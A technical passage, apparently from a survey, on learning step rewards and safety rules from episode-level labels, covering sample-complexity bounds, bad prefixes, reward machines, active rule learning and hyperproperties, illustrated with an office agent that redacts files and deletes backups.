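### Step scores from restarted episodes

If the firm can restart the agent at a chosen step, it can obtain step scores from episode labels more directly. It makes the agent take a given action, lets a fixed policy μ finish the episode, and records the outcome. The average outcome over many restarts estimates Q for that action. Subtracting V, the average outcome when μ also chooses the action at that state, gives the advantage.

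Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy μ can serve as step rewards. For every other policy π, the expected sum of these advantages along π's episodes equals π's expected total minus μ's expected total. Since μ's expected total is the same for every π, these rewards rank policies in the same order as the original totals, even if μ is a poor policy. To check a cost limit, the firm only needs to add back μ's average total, which it can estimate from ordinary episode scores.

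Using Q as the step reward can fail because adding Q across steps counts delayed harm more than once. Suppose emailing an unredacted file causes a loss of 1 immediately, while starting a script causes a loss of 0.7 one step later. Q is −1 for the email. For the script, Q is −0.7 at the start and −0.7 again at the next step, for a total of −1.4. An agent trained on these rewards would send the email, although the script does less harm. If μ always starts the script, the advantages are −0.3 for the email and 0 for the script, which rank the two actions correctly.

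Jia and colleagues construct a case in which training with Q values as rewards loses at least a third of the largest possible total reward. They say that using estimated Q values this way is common in training language models.

### The price of a single score

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) find the exact power of H in the number of episodes needed. Each step has a reward between 0 and 1, so an episode's total can be as high as H. Their algorithm, OPAC, repeatedly finds step rewards that fit the episode scores and give the current policy the lowest value the data allow, then shifts the policy towards actions that still score well under those rewards. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² episodes. With rewards on the same scale, the bound by Jia and colleagues grows as H⁵.

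Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on H⁴ in general, because order H⁴/ε² episodes can be necessary even when C is only 2. They compare this with a 2021 result by Xie, Jiang and colleagues that learning from step rewards can require at least order H³/ε² episodes. In the worst case, having one score per episode instead of a reward for each step multiplies the number of episodes needed by at most order H.

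However, labeling every step takes H labels per episode, so H³/ε² episodes need H⁴/ε² labels, the same order as with one score per episode. These worst-case bounds therefore don't show that step labels reduce the total number of labels.

The hard case in the H⁴ proof shows why so many labels are needed. The agent goes through H steps in a fixed order and chooses between two actions at each. One action has a slightly higher reward than the other, and in the recorded episodes the agent chose at random. The episode's score is closer to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down than to a careful estimate, because it is always either 0 or H, although its average equals the true total. With H = 20 and a true total of 11, the score is 20 in 55 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest.

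On this chain, the number of episodes needed depends on the noise in the labels. If σ is the typical random error in a label, the firm can use n episodes to estimate the difference between the two actions at each step to within order σ/√n. A wrong choice then loses at most about that much per step, or Hσ/√n in total. Keeping the total loss below ε therefore takes on the order of H²σ²/ε² episodes.

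| What people report | σ² is of order | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy score for every step | 1 | order H²/ε² |
| One total, as noisy as H step scores added up | H | order H³/ε² |
| One score of 0 or H | H² | order H⁴/ε² |
| The exact total | 0 | H + 1 chosen episodes |

For exact totals, the firm needs one starting episode and one more for each step, with only that step's action changed.

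On the same chain, episode scores of 0 or H need H² times as many episodes as step scores, a larger gap than in the worst-case comparison. The gap shrinks to a factor of H if the person scoring the episode is as accurate as someone who scores each step and adds up the results. The H³ lower bound for step rewards comes from harder environments than this chain.

These formulas show how the number of labels needed grows, but they don't give the number needed in practice. In Ren and Xie's proof, the guaranteed shortfall with n episodes of H steps is H²/(1024√n), provided n is at least 64H². With 20 steps and 25,600 episodes, that is about 0.002 out of a possible total of 20.

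Ren and Xie also extend OPAC to comparisons between pairs of episodes. They describe the dependence on horizon and coverage as unchanged apart from constants of the comparison model, but those constants also depend on the horizon. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model with consistency β = 1 and H is 20, one constant multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by about 970 million. The bound has to allow for episodes whose totals differ by 20, a gap too large for comparisons to measure in practice. Comparing episodes with similar totals would probably take far fewer labels. But Jia and colleagues' bound for comparisons also grows exponentially with the range of totals, and they consider this growth a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

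### When one unsafe step makes the whole episode unsafe

All of these bounds assume that rewards or costs add up. Ren and Xie show that the bounds are very different when an episode counts as safe only if every step is safe.

Their hard case is again a chain with two possible actions at each step. Suppose the office agent goes through 20 files in a fixed order and either archives or deletes each one. For each file, exactly one action is safe, and the firm doesn't know which. There are 2²⁰ possible rules, and each makes exactly one sequence of 20 actions safe. In the recorded episodes, the agent chose at random.

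Any two of these rules give different labels to only two sequences, the safe sequence under each rule. A random episode is one of these two with probability 2/2²⁰ = 1/2¹⁹, so the chance that n episodes include either is at most n/2¹⁹. If they include neither, every label is "unsafe" under both rules, and the learner has to guess which rule is correct.

A guess is wrong under at least one of the rules with probability ½ or more. A policy that favours the wrong action for even one file completes a safe episode at most half the time, while the best policy always does. Under the worse of the two rules, the expected shortfall is therefore at least

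½ × ½ × (1 − n/2¹⁹).

This falls below 1/8 only if n/2¹⁹ is greater than ½, so the firm needs more than 2¹⁸ = 262,144 labelled episodes. In general, the number needed grows in proportion to 2^H.

With step labels, a single episode is enough, because its 20 labels determine whether archiving or deleting is right for each of the 20 files. For example, if archiving the first file is labelled "unsafe", deleting is right for that file.

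This is consistent with Sabato and Tishby's theorem that the data needed to predict bag labels grows only logarithmically with bag length. Prediction is trivial here because always predicting "unsafe" is wrong on one random episode in 1,048,576, but doing so doesn't help the firm find the safe sequence.

Reporting the first failed step prevents the explosion in the number of labels needed if the firm can also choose the episodes. The firm starts with any sequence of actions. If the first failure is at file 7, the actions for files 1 to 6 were right and the action for file 7 was wrong. The firm changes that action and runs the new sequence, which must get past file 7. Each run identifies the right action for at least one more file, so 20 runs are always enough.

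Knowing the first failed step helps much less if the firm can't choose the episodes. A random episode shows what to do with the last file only if the first 19 actions were all correct, which happens on average once in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 episodes. Choosing the episodes also helps little if people only label them "safe" or "unsafe", because the firm still has to try one sequence after another.

| What people report | Random recordings | Freely chosen episodes |
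|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | about 1,050,000 on average | about 524,000 on average |
| First failed step | about 524,000 on average | 10.5 on average, at most 20 |
| Exact number of unsafe steps | usually 20 or fewer | at most 20 |
| A label for every step | 1 | 1 |

The table gives the number of episodes needed to find all 20 safe actions. An exact count works so well because it turns the problem back into one of adding up costs. If people can count violations reliably, asking how many occurred instead of whether any did means far fewer episodes are needed here, even if nobody reports where the violations were.

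### How often violations happen

In this example, half of all available actions are unsafe, and a random episode contains ten violations on average. The bound therefore doesn't describe an agent that rarely breaks the rules. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, of 20-step episodes are safe. Each safe episode shows that all the actions in it are safe.

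The difficulty can return when episodes are long. At the same violation rate of 1 per cent per step, only about 0.7 per cent of 500-step episodes are safe. The difficulty depends on the expected number of violations per episode, which is 0.2 for the short episodes and 5 for the long ones. Chirra and colleagues used step labels in their driving tasks for the same reason.

Ren and Xie measure how much information an aggregation rule destroys with a *reward process coefficient*, κ. For two candidate sets of step rewards, it compares

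(sum over steps of the mean squared difference in step reward) / (mean squared difference in episode outcome),

where the means are over the recorded episodes. κ is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. A large κ means that two rules can disagree about many steps and still give almost the same episode labels.

For the 20 files, two rules that disagree about every file have a ratio of 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10.5 million. If the label were the sum of the step rewards, the ratio would be 1 for any two rules on the same recordings. The ratio also depends on how the recorded agent chose its actions. If it chose the safe action 99 per cent of the time, the ratio for the true rule and a rule that differs from it on one file is about 1.2 with safe-or-unsafe labels. If it chose at random, the ratio for the same two rules is 524,288.

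A second coefficient, χ, measures information lost in planning. When an episode counts as safe only if every step is safe, the value of a right action now is multiplied by the chance that the rest of the episode is safe. If that chance is one in a million, right and wrong actions have almost the same value, near zero. If it is always at least v, χ is at most 1/v². When rewards are summed over steps, χ is 1. Ren and Xie prove that if both coefficients stay moderate, the number of episodes a generalised version of OPAC needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. Their proof requires the aggregation rule to be known and to have a suitable step-by-step form.

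Scoring an episode by its worst step falls outside that guarantee and can be even less informative. If every recorded episode ends with the same serious incident and nothing earlier is as bad, all episodes get the same score. κ is then infinite, and no number of scores will distinguish two rules that differ only on the smaller incidents.

### When the agent has to explore

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for an agent that can collect new episodes as it learns, when rewards add up and people score only the total. With totals between 0 and 1, the number of episodes required grows with C_cov H³/ε² times a measure of how complex the candidate reward and value functions are. C_cov, the *coverability*, is the lowest C that any single data set could achieve for all the policies under consideration. This bound is within a factor of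 about H of the bound for a comparable algorithm with step rewards.

The order of the calculations matters. A learner that first fits step rewards and then picks a policy can get stuck, as a two-step example by Chen and colleagues shows:

| | First step | Then action A | Then action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Rival rewards | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

An episode with action B has a total of 0.39 under both the true and the rival rewards. If the learner adopts the rival rewards, it keeps choosing B and never sees the total of 0.40 for A that would rule them out. Chen and colleagues avoid this by choosing the rewards and the estimated values together, favouring combinations with a higher predicted total. The highest predicted total is 0.40 under the true rewards and 0.39 under the rival rewards, so the learner tries A.

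Even so, an agent that has to explore can need exponentially fewer step labels than episode labels. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the agent picks one of many directions in a d-dimensional space, one of which is the hidden target. The first reward rises as the chosen direction gets closer to the target, and the second falls by the same amount. Only the target earns a small bonus.

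With step rewards, every attempt shows how close the agent is to the target direction, and on the order of d²/ε² episodes are enough. The two clues cancel in the total, so every wrong direction has an expected total of 2/3, however close it is to the target, which has 7/9. The agent can only try directions one by one, and the construction allows 1.5^(d/2) of them, or about 640 million for d = 100. The number of episodes needed to find a policy with a shortfall of at most 0.1 is therefore e^Ω(d), which grows at least exponentially in d.

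### Why the results don't contradict each other

Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels work better in practice, the reason is probably the algorithms people use, since episode labels contain nearly enough information. This is reasonable when an episode's cost is the sum of its steps' costs and the recordings cover the relevant steps, but it doesn't apply to tasks in which one wrong step ruins the result. Ren and Xie point out that mathematical reasoning is often such a task, because a solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

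Ren and Xie's two hard cases isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. Both use the same kind of chain and random recordings, and C is 2 in both. The number of episodes grows as H⁴ when rewards are additive, but as 2^H when an episode is safe only if every step is safe. Covering single steps well is therefore enough in the additive case but not in the other.

The second case becomes additive if the state includes the entire history and the last step carries the whole reward. But then every sequence of actions leads to a different final state, which raises C from 2 to 2²⁰. The number of labels needed is still exponential, now because of coverage rather than the aggregation rule.

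The example by Chen and colleagues has additive rewards and only two steps, but its coverage is poor. No data set can cover 640 million directions well, so C_cov is about 640 million and their upper bound is just as large. Step labels avoid this problem because the agent can locate the target from a simple pattern in the individual rewards, which is not visible in the totals.

Coverage is a particular problem for language models. Jia and colleagues note that when each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, covering single steps is essentially the same as covering whole episodes. The polynomial guarantee is then of little use unless a much shorter description of the state contains everything relevant. For the office agent, that description might list which files are open, which ones the agent has redacted and whether the backup still exists.

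## Rules about the order of events

A short description of the state helps only if it contains the facts that matter. Rule (2) requires redaction between reading a client file and sending an email. The firm knows which facts matter for this rule because it wrote the rule, but a learner given only labelled episodes must infer them.

### Bad prefixes

Once the agent has emailed an unredacted file, nothing it does later can make the episode acceptable. "Read, send" is therefore a *bad prefix*, an opening part of an episode after which no continuation is safe. Under the formal definition in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), a rule is a safety property if every episode that breaks it contains a bad prefix. Rules (1), (2) and (3) are all safety properties because the first deletion, the first unredacted email and the fourth email each complete a bad prefix.

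No partial record can show that an agent has broken the rule "after a data leak, tell the client", because the agent may still write to the client at the next step. Alpern and Schneider call such a requirement a *liveness property*. They prove that every rule about single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "ask for approval, and send nothing before you do" forbids the agent from sending emails before it asks and also requires it to ask eventually.

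The formal sense of "safety" thus excludes some rules that most people would call safety rules, such as telling the client about a leak. Adding a deadline makes this a safety rule in the formal sense, because if the agent must write within ten steps, the tenth silent step completes a bad prefix. The formal sense also includes some rules that have little to do with danger, such as serving clients in the order they arrive. Rules (4) and (5) fall outside both definitions because no single episode can break them. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) introduces a logic for rules that compare episodes.

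These definitions concern runs that can go on forever. When an episode ends after H steps, the complete record shows whether the agent told the client, but a reviewer has to wait for the end. Once a partial run breaks a safety property, a reviewer can call it unsafe and never has to revise the verdict. A single answer to "where did this become unacceptable?" therefore labels every opening part of the episode. If a 20-step episode first breaks rule (2) at step 7, the openings of one to six steps are safe and the 14 longer ones are unsafe.

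### Rule (2) as a machine with three states

A small machine can keep track of rule (2). It starts with no unredacted file held and updates its state after every action.

| Machine's state | After "read" | After "redact" | After "send" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unredacted file held | Unredacted file held | No change | No change |
| Unredacted file held | No change | No unredacted file held | Rule broken |
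| Rule broken | No change | No change | No change |

Deleting a backup and asking for approval never change the machine's state. An episode is unsafe if the machine ends in the "rule broken" state, which it can't leave. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) uses similar machines for safety properties, except that they have no transition for a forbidden step.

Adding the machine's state to the agent's state turns rule (2) into a ban on certain single steps. A *reward machine* does the same for rewards by attaching a number to each transition. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), it keeps enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one. A standard reward machine always gives the same sequence the same reward, so it can't represent scores that vary at random. The paper adds random outputs to represent them.

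The memory can grow quickly. The machine above handles one file at a time. If the agent can hold ten files and must redact each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of held and redacted files, plus the "rule broken" state.

The machine also depends on what the log records. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the recorded events to contain enough information to determine the reward. If the office log leaves out redactions, "read, redact, send" and "read, send" produce the same log, so no machine that reads it can distinguish them. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) addresses a milder problem, in which the log contains the events but may record them incorrectly.

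Episode labels can distinguish rule (2) from simpler rivals if, for each rival, the labelled episodes include one that it and rule (2) classify differently. The last rival in the table allows every email once the agent has redacted something after its first reading.

| Episode | Rule (2) | Never send after any reading | Redact at some point before sending | One redaction after the first reading is enough |
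|---|---|---|---|---|
| send | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| read, send | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| read, redact, send | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| redact, read, send | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| read, redact, read, send | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe |

Labeling the most obvious breach, "read, send", does not help distinguish the four rules, because all of them forbid it. Labeling "read, redact, send" safe rules out "never send after any reading". Labeling "redact, read, send" unsafe rules out "redact at some point before sending", and so does labeling "send" alone safe. Ruling out the last rival requires a label on a run in which the agent reads again after redacting.

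### Why a rule with a longer memory always fits

There is always another rule of this kind that fits all the labels as well as rule (2) does. If the longest labelled episode has 50 steps, for example, one such rule agrees with rule (2) for 50 steps and allows everything afterwards. This other rule needs a machine with about 100 states because it has to count the steps.

A fixed horizon doesn't remove the problem. With five actions and 20 steps, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible episodes. For any full-length episode that nobody has labelled, there is a rule that differs from rule (2) only on that episode.

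If the number of states is limited, a finite set of labelled episodes can identify the rule. By a standard result in automata theory, two machines with at most n states each either agree on every episode or disagree on some episode of at most 2n − 2 steps, which is four steps for n = 3. If doing nothing is safe and the agent can perform its five actions in any order, labels on the 780 episodes of one to four steps (5 + 25 + 125 + 625) identify rule (2) among all machines with up to three states. The last rival in the table needs four states, so the limit excludes it without any labels. The labels can't confirm the limit, which has to come from what the firm knows about its own rules.

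Labelling every short episode soon becomes impossible. For a machine with ten states, the relevant length is 18 steps, and there are about 3.8 trillion episodes of that length. Using only the labels available is also hard, because finding the smallest machine that fits them is NP-complete, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) notes that learning rules written as logical formulas is computationally hard too.

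In 1967, Mark Gold studied whether a learner that keeps receiving labels eventually settles on the right rule and stays with it. If the learner sees both acceptable and unacceptable examples, it can go through the machines from smallest to largest and keep the first one that fits all the labels so far. Some label eventually contradicts each wrong machine that comes before the right one, so the learner does settle, although it cannot detect when it has done so.

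Gold proved that approved examples alone are not enough to learn the class of rules that such machines can express. Suppose the firm may have any limit on emails per episode, or none, and the approved episodes so far contain up to seven emails. A learner that always guesses the lowest limit that fits will keep raising its guess forever if there is no limit. If a learner instead guesses "no limit" when the limit is seven, no approved episode can correct it, but one rejected episode with eight emails would.

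### Letting the learner choose the episodes

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, describes what a learner can achieve by asking questions. Her algorithm from 1987, now known as L*, asks for verdicts on episodes it chooses. It also proposes complete rules, and for each wrong proposal the teacher must supply a counterexample, an episode that the proposed rule gets wrong. If rule (2) is the firm's only rule, the algorithm could proceed like this:

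1. The learner asks about each of the five actions alone. All are safe, so it proposes that everything is allowed.
2. The firm replies with the counterexample "read, send".
3. The learner compares doing nothing with "read". Both are safe so far, but adding "send" is safe after the first and unsafe after the second. They must therefore be different states of the machine.
4. The learner tries every action after each opening it has found. "Read, redact" is safe, and so is "read, redact, send", which matches the verdicts for doing nothing. Redaction must lead back to the first state.

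The verdicts that define the three states are:

| Opening | If the episode stops there | If the agent then sends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | safe | safe |
| read | safe | unsafe |
| read, send | unsafe | unsafe |

The procedure takes 29 verdicts, one counterexample and a final confirmation, compared with 780 verdicts for labelling every short episode. Ten of the 29 verdicts are for continuations of "read, send". A learner built to find only safety properties can skip those, which leaves 19.

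In general, the running time of L* grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Angluin shows that without counterexamples, finding a single permitted sequence of n two-way choices can take 2ⁿ − 1 questions, or 1,048,575 for n = 20. This is why the office agent had such trouble finding the one safe way through 20 files.

Angluin doubts that a human expert can reliably say whether a proposed rule is exactly right. The substitute is to test it on random labelled episodes. For the i-th proposal, the learner needs

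(1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

episodes, and it accepts the rule if all their labels agree with it. The probability of ever accepting a rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of episodes is then at most δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 369 episodes and the second 439.

This test is weak at catching rare violations, which is where safety matters most. If one run in 1,000 contains an unredacted email, the proposal "everything is allowed" has a 69 per cent chance of passing all 369 checks. Accepting it doesn't violate the guarantee, because it is wrong on only 0.1 per cent of runs. To catch such errors reliably, the firm would have to test a much higher share of runs with emails after readings than occurs naturally.

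*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces the verdicts with comparisons between sequences and obtains guarantees similar to those of L*, but someone still has to check complete proposals. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, drop that requirement. Their teacher labels episodes and, if able, answers questions in ordinary language. The rules are formulas in *temporal logic*, which has operators such as G for "always" and U for "until". Rule (2) becomes

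G(read → (G ¬send ∨ (¬send U redact))),

or "after any reading, either never send or don't send until you have redacted".

The learner lists all formulas up to a chosen size that fit the labels so far. It then looks for an episode on which its current formula and another candidate disagree, and requests a label for that episode. Either label rules out at least one of the two formulas. For example, the learner could request a label for "read, redact, send" to choose between rule (2) and "never send after any reading". If the two formulas agree on every episode, they are equivalent, and the learner discards the other candidate without requesting a label.

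In Roy and Huang's main example, a robot must deliver each object it picks up before picking up another. At one point, the learner's leading formula requires only that a delivery come later. The teacher refutes this formula by rejecting the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver". The learner needed 20 labels to find the rule, or 16 after a hint that a delivery should follow each pickup.

Roy and Huang prove that a learner that compares its guess with every rival formula finds the right rule if that rule is among the formulas it searches. It found all 36 rules in tests. After ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 more when it could invent any sequence of events, and 2.5 more when the episodes had to be possible in a given environment, with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16 per cent.

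In a fixed environment, the learner identifies the rule only to the extent that episodes possible in that environment distinguish it from other rules. For example, if every episode started with the backup in place, the learner could not tell rule (1) from the lockdown rule.

In these tests, the teacher was a program that labelled every episode correctly. People would make mistakes, and one wrong label permanently removes the true rule from the list. If a person has an independent 5 per cent chance of mislabelling each episode, the chance of 16 correct labels in a row is only 44 per cent. Having several people label each episode would help, and would probably be affordable because there are so few episodes.

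*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) studies a learner that sees raw states and information about the policy, but no rewards or event labels. The paper establishes which recordings are enough to learn the reward machine. The learner can also request longer versions of recordings it already has.

### Learning the memory with a neural network

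All these methods need somebody to name the events, such as "read" and "redact". *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) trains a neural network to find the relevant history on its own. The network processes an episode step by step, updates a memory of two numbers, and estimates a reward for each step. Training adjusts the network until its estimates add up to the episode's score.

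They tested this on five simulated tasks in which the visible state leaves out something that affects the reward.

| Task | What earns reward | What the network must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Being in the treasure zone after step 50; before that, it costs reward | The time |
| Moving | Being in a treasure zone that moves from side to side | The time, which determines the zone's position |
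| Key | Being in the treasure zone after fetching a key | Whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | Being in the treasure zone, with more reward after longer charging | The charge |
| Lunar Lander | Spending 50 steps on a landing pad, then taking off and hovering | Steps spent on the pad |

The first four tasks used 5,000 episodes of 100 steps each, and Lunar Lander used 9,762 episodes of up to 500 steps. The Key task is the closest to rule (2) because the value of a step depends on an earlier step. But it is easier than rule (2) because the agent never loses the key, whereas in rule (2) every new reading cancels the effect of an earlier redaction.

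Early and colleagues compared a network without memory with three designs with memory. Two of these estimate step rewards and add them up. The "total only" design predicts the score directly, and they calculated its step rewards afterwards from changes in the prediction. The table gives mean squared errors for Key.

| Network | Error in episode score | Error in step reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
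| Memory, total only | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Memory, step rewards, direct access to the current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

Networks with memory can predict the scores. But a developer who checked only the predicted scores would have picked the network that predicted them best, which was almost as bad at step rewards as the network without memory.

An agent needs the memory as well as the reward. Early and colleagues found that agents performed poorly when they received the true rewards but couldn't see the hidden information. Agents that used the last network in the table for both rewards and memory came closest to the performance of agents with full information, and exceeded it in Timer and Lunar Lander. In the office example, even a perfect penalty for unredacted emails won't produce a good policy if the agent can't tell whether the file it holds is redacted.

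Early and colleagues acknowledge that their labels came from a program and that numerical scores contain more information than the verdicts people usually give. They also swapped scores between episodes to imitate labelling mistakes. In four tasks, excluding Lunar Lander, at least 30 per cent of the labels had to be swapped before the best network did as badly as the memoryless one did with correct labels. The exception was step rewards in Timer.

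The choice of episodes is probably a bigger obstacle in practice. For the Key task, Early and colleagues generated random episodes and kept a fixed mix: half reached the treasure with the key, a quarter had the key but never reached the treasure, and a quarter never had the key. They could do this because they knew that the key mattered. They also knew that two numbers were enough memory for every task. A firm still trying to discover why reviewers reject some emails would know neither. Training was also unreliable. The Lunar Lander results cover only the best five of ten networks, because most of the others got stuck.

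In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) trained a network with memory on safe-or-unsafe labels instead of scores. The network multiplied together a factor for each step, as the later TraCeS does. A program again supplied the labels, using a history-dependent criterion that the learner never saw. A policy that ignored the network's summary of the history could not fully comply with the constraint.

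Low and Kumar assume that a run is safe exactly when every stretch of consecutive steps within it is safe. Rule (2) fits this assumption, since cutting steps off either end of a safe run can't create a breach. The rule "never delete a backup without approval" doesn't, because a run in which the agent asks, gets approval and deletes is acceptable, but the deletion on its own looks like a breach. When an earlier step can make a later one acceptable, people should label stretches that start at the beginning of the episode, so that they can see whether the agent got approval.

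## Labels on whole policies

Rule (4) limits backup deletions to one episode in 1,000, and rule (5) says that asking for approval must not depend on the client's nationality. No single episode can break either rule. Episode labels are still enough to check rule (4), because a rate is an average over single episodes. Rule (5) compares episodes with each other, so separate verdicts on episodes, however many, cannot show whether a policy breaks it.

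### Estimating a rate

To check rule (4), the firm can run the agent many times and count the episodes in which it deletes a backup. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher. Each episode then has at most a 0.999 chance of being clean, so the chance that n independent episodes are all clean is at most 0.999ⁿ. If the firm wants such a policy to pass the test no more than 5 per cent of the time, it needs

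0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

An agent that completes 2,995 episodes without deleting a backup therefore has a rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence.

Good policies can fail this test. A policy that deletes a backup in one episode in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one deletion in 2,995 episodes. The firm can plan to tolerate one deletion, but then it needs 4,742 episodes. It has to choose the plan in advance, because the 95 per cent figure doesn't hold if it keeps testing until the results look good enough.

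The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. If the firm repeats 30 different jobs about 100 times each, and the agent does much the same thing every time, the test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent episodes. The test jobs must be like those in real use, and the policy must stay the same, so each update restarts the count. The labels must also be correct. If reviewers miss half of the deletions, the firm needs 5,990 clean episodes. The 5 per cent applies to only one policy. If the firm tests 20 policies that all have a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes.

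A reviewer's general impression of the agent cannot replace a count of deletions. If a policy makes a deletion in 1 in 1,000 episodes, a reviewer who watches 50 episodes will see no deletion 95 per cent of the time.

Episode labels show how often the agent deletes backups, but not the highest rate the firm will accept. To learn that limit, a learner needs verdicts on whole policies. If the managers accept a policy that deletes a backup in one episode in 2,000 and reject one that does so in one in 500, the limit lies between those rates. The managers can give these verdicts from the rates, without watching any episodes.

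### Why separate verdicts can't reveal rule (5)

Suppose each episode concerns one client, who is either Brazilian or German, and the jobs are otherwise the same. The agent either asks for approval or doesn't, so there are four possible episodes and four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Brazilian client | German client | Rule (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | asks | asks | obeys |
| Never ask | doesn't ask | doesn't ask | obeys |
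| Ask only about Brazilians | asks | doesn't ask | breaks |
| Ask only about Germans | doesn't ask | asks | breaks |

With labels on single episodes, the firm can't tell rule (5) from having no rule. Suppose a policy obeyed the rule exactly when all its episodes passed. "Always ask" and "never ask" both obey the rule, so the two episodes of each must pass. Those are all four possible episodes, so every policy passes, including "ask only about Brazilians", which breaks the rule.

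Scores don't help either. Suppose people give each episode a score, and the firm accepts a policy if its average score is at least d. Let p be the share of Brazilian clients. Write a for the score when the agent asks and n for the score when it doesn't, with B or G for the nationality. The averages are

- always ask: p·a_B + (1 − p)·a_G
- never ask: p·n_B + (1 − p)·n_G
- ask only about Brazilians: p·a_B + (1 − p)·n_G
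- ask only about Germans: p·n_B + (1 − p)·a_G

The first two averages add up to the same total as the last two. If "always ask" and "never ask" both reach d, that total is at least 2d, so at least one of the discriminating policies must reach d too. The argument holds when every score is 0 or 1, so a limit on the rate of bad episodes, like the one in rule (4), can't express rule (5), however people define a bad episode.

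### Judging matched pairs

People have to judge episodes together to catch a breach of rule (5). An ordinary rule about episodes is a set of acceptable episodes, while a *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable sets of episodes. A policy satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all episodes that the policy can produce is one of those acceptable sets.

The idea of a bad prefix also applies to whole policies. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2019) covers rules for which every breach shows up in the opening parts of at most k episodes. Once those openings have occurred, nothing later in those episodes or in any others can make the policy acceptable. An ordinary safety property has k = 1. The rule "use at most two different wordings when refusing a request" has k = 3, because it takes three differently worded refusals to show a breach.

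A strict version of rule (5) has k = 2. If two jobs are the same except perhaps for the client's nationality, the agent must ask for approval in both or in neither. The firm can test this with a *matched pair*, which is two episodes with the same request, file and backup but different client nationalities. If the agent asks in only one, it has broken the strict rule. Unmatched episodes prove much less, since the agent may have asked about the Brazilian client because that client's file was larger.

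Computer security has many rules of this form. Koleini and colleagues discuss one called *observational determinism*, which requires that if two runs look the same at the start to users without clearance, they continue to look the same to those users. In the office example, nationality is the secret, and an outsider can see requests for approval. Koleini and colleagues also describe *self-composition*, which combines two copies of the system so that a rule about pairs of runs becomes a rule about single runs. The firm can do much the same by putting the records of two matched episodes side by side and asking for one verdict on the joint record.

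By the same calculation as for rule (4), finding no difference in 2,995 matched pairs (5,990 episodes) shows that the agent treats fewer than one pair in 1,000 differently. The pairs must also include the cases in which the agent discriminates. If the agent asks only about Brazilians with invoices above €50,000, pairs with small invoices will never reveal the discrimination.

An agent that acts at random can fail the strict version even if it treats both nationalities equally. If it tosses a coin before each job and asks for approval on heads, half of its matched pairs will differ. Another agent might ask for approval on jobs for 90 per cent of Brazilians and 10 per cent of Germans. Hyperproperties of this kind depend only on which episodes are possible, and both agents can produce all four, so none can distinguish the two agents. The firm has to compare how often an agent asks for approval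 with each nationality. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50 and 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs just under 400 clients of each nationality.

Some relational rules can't be checked with any finite number of episodes. Suppose the agent's emails must not reveal that a client is under investigation. Then for every run about a client under investigation, the agent must be capable of a run with the same emails about a client who isn't. Koleini and colleagues show how to write such rules, which require a second run to exist. The agent may be capable of that second run even if the firm has never seen it, so the episodes so far can't prove a breach.

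### Learning a rule about several episodes

Angluin's algorithm learns a rule by asking for verdicts on examples and proposing complete rules. Finkbeiner and colleagues adapt it to k-safety properties. Their learner builds a machine that reads k episodes, one step from each at a time, and reports a violation when the steps read so far jointly break the property. The learner starts without being given k.

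1. It begins with single episodes. It asks whether various openings are already unacceptable and builds a machine from the answers.
2. It proposes this machine to the teacher, who either accepts it or gives a counterexample.
3. If the counterexample consists of two openings that are acceptable separately but not together, the learner switches to pairs. It rewrites each opening it has asked about as a pair of identical copies, so it keeps all the earlier answers.
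4. It asks about the new pairs, proposes a new machine, and continues until the teacher accepts.

The order of the episodes in a pair does not matter, so the learner can also check that its machine gives the same result when the episodes are swapped.

In an example from the paper, adapted here to an office setting, the agent must ask for approval at the first step, and any two episodes must match at every step on whether the agent asks. From single episodes, the learner finds only the first requirement. The teacher then presents two episodes in which the agent asks at the first step, but only in one does it ask again at the second. After this counterexample, the learner considers pairs of episodes and finds the whole rule.

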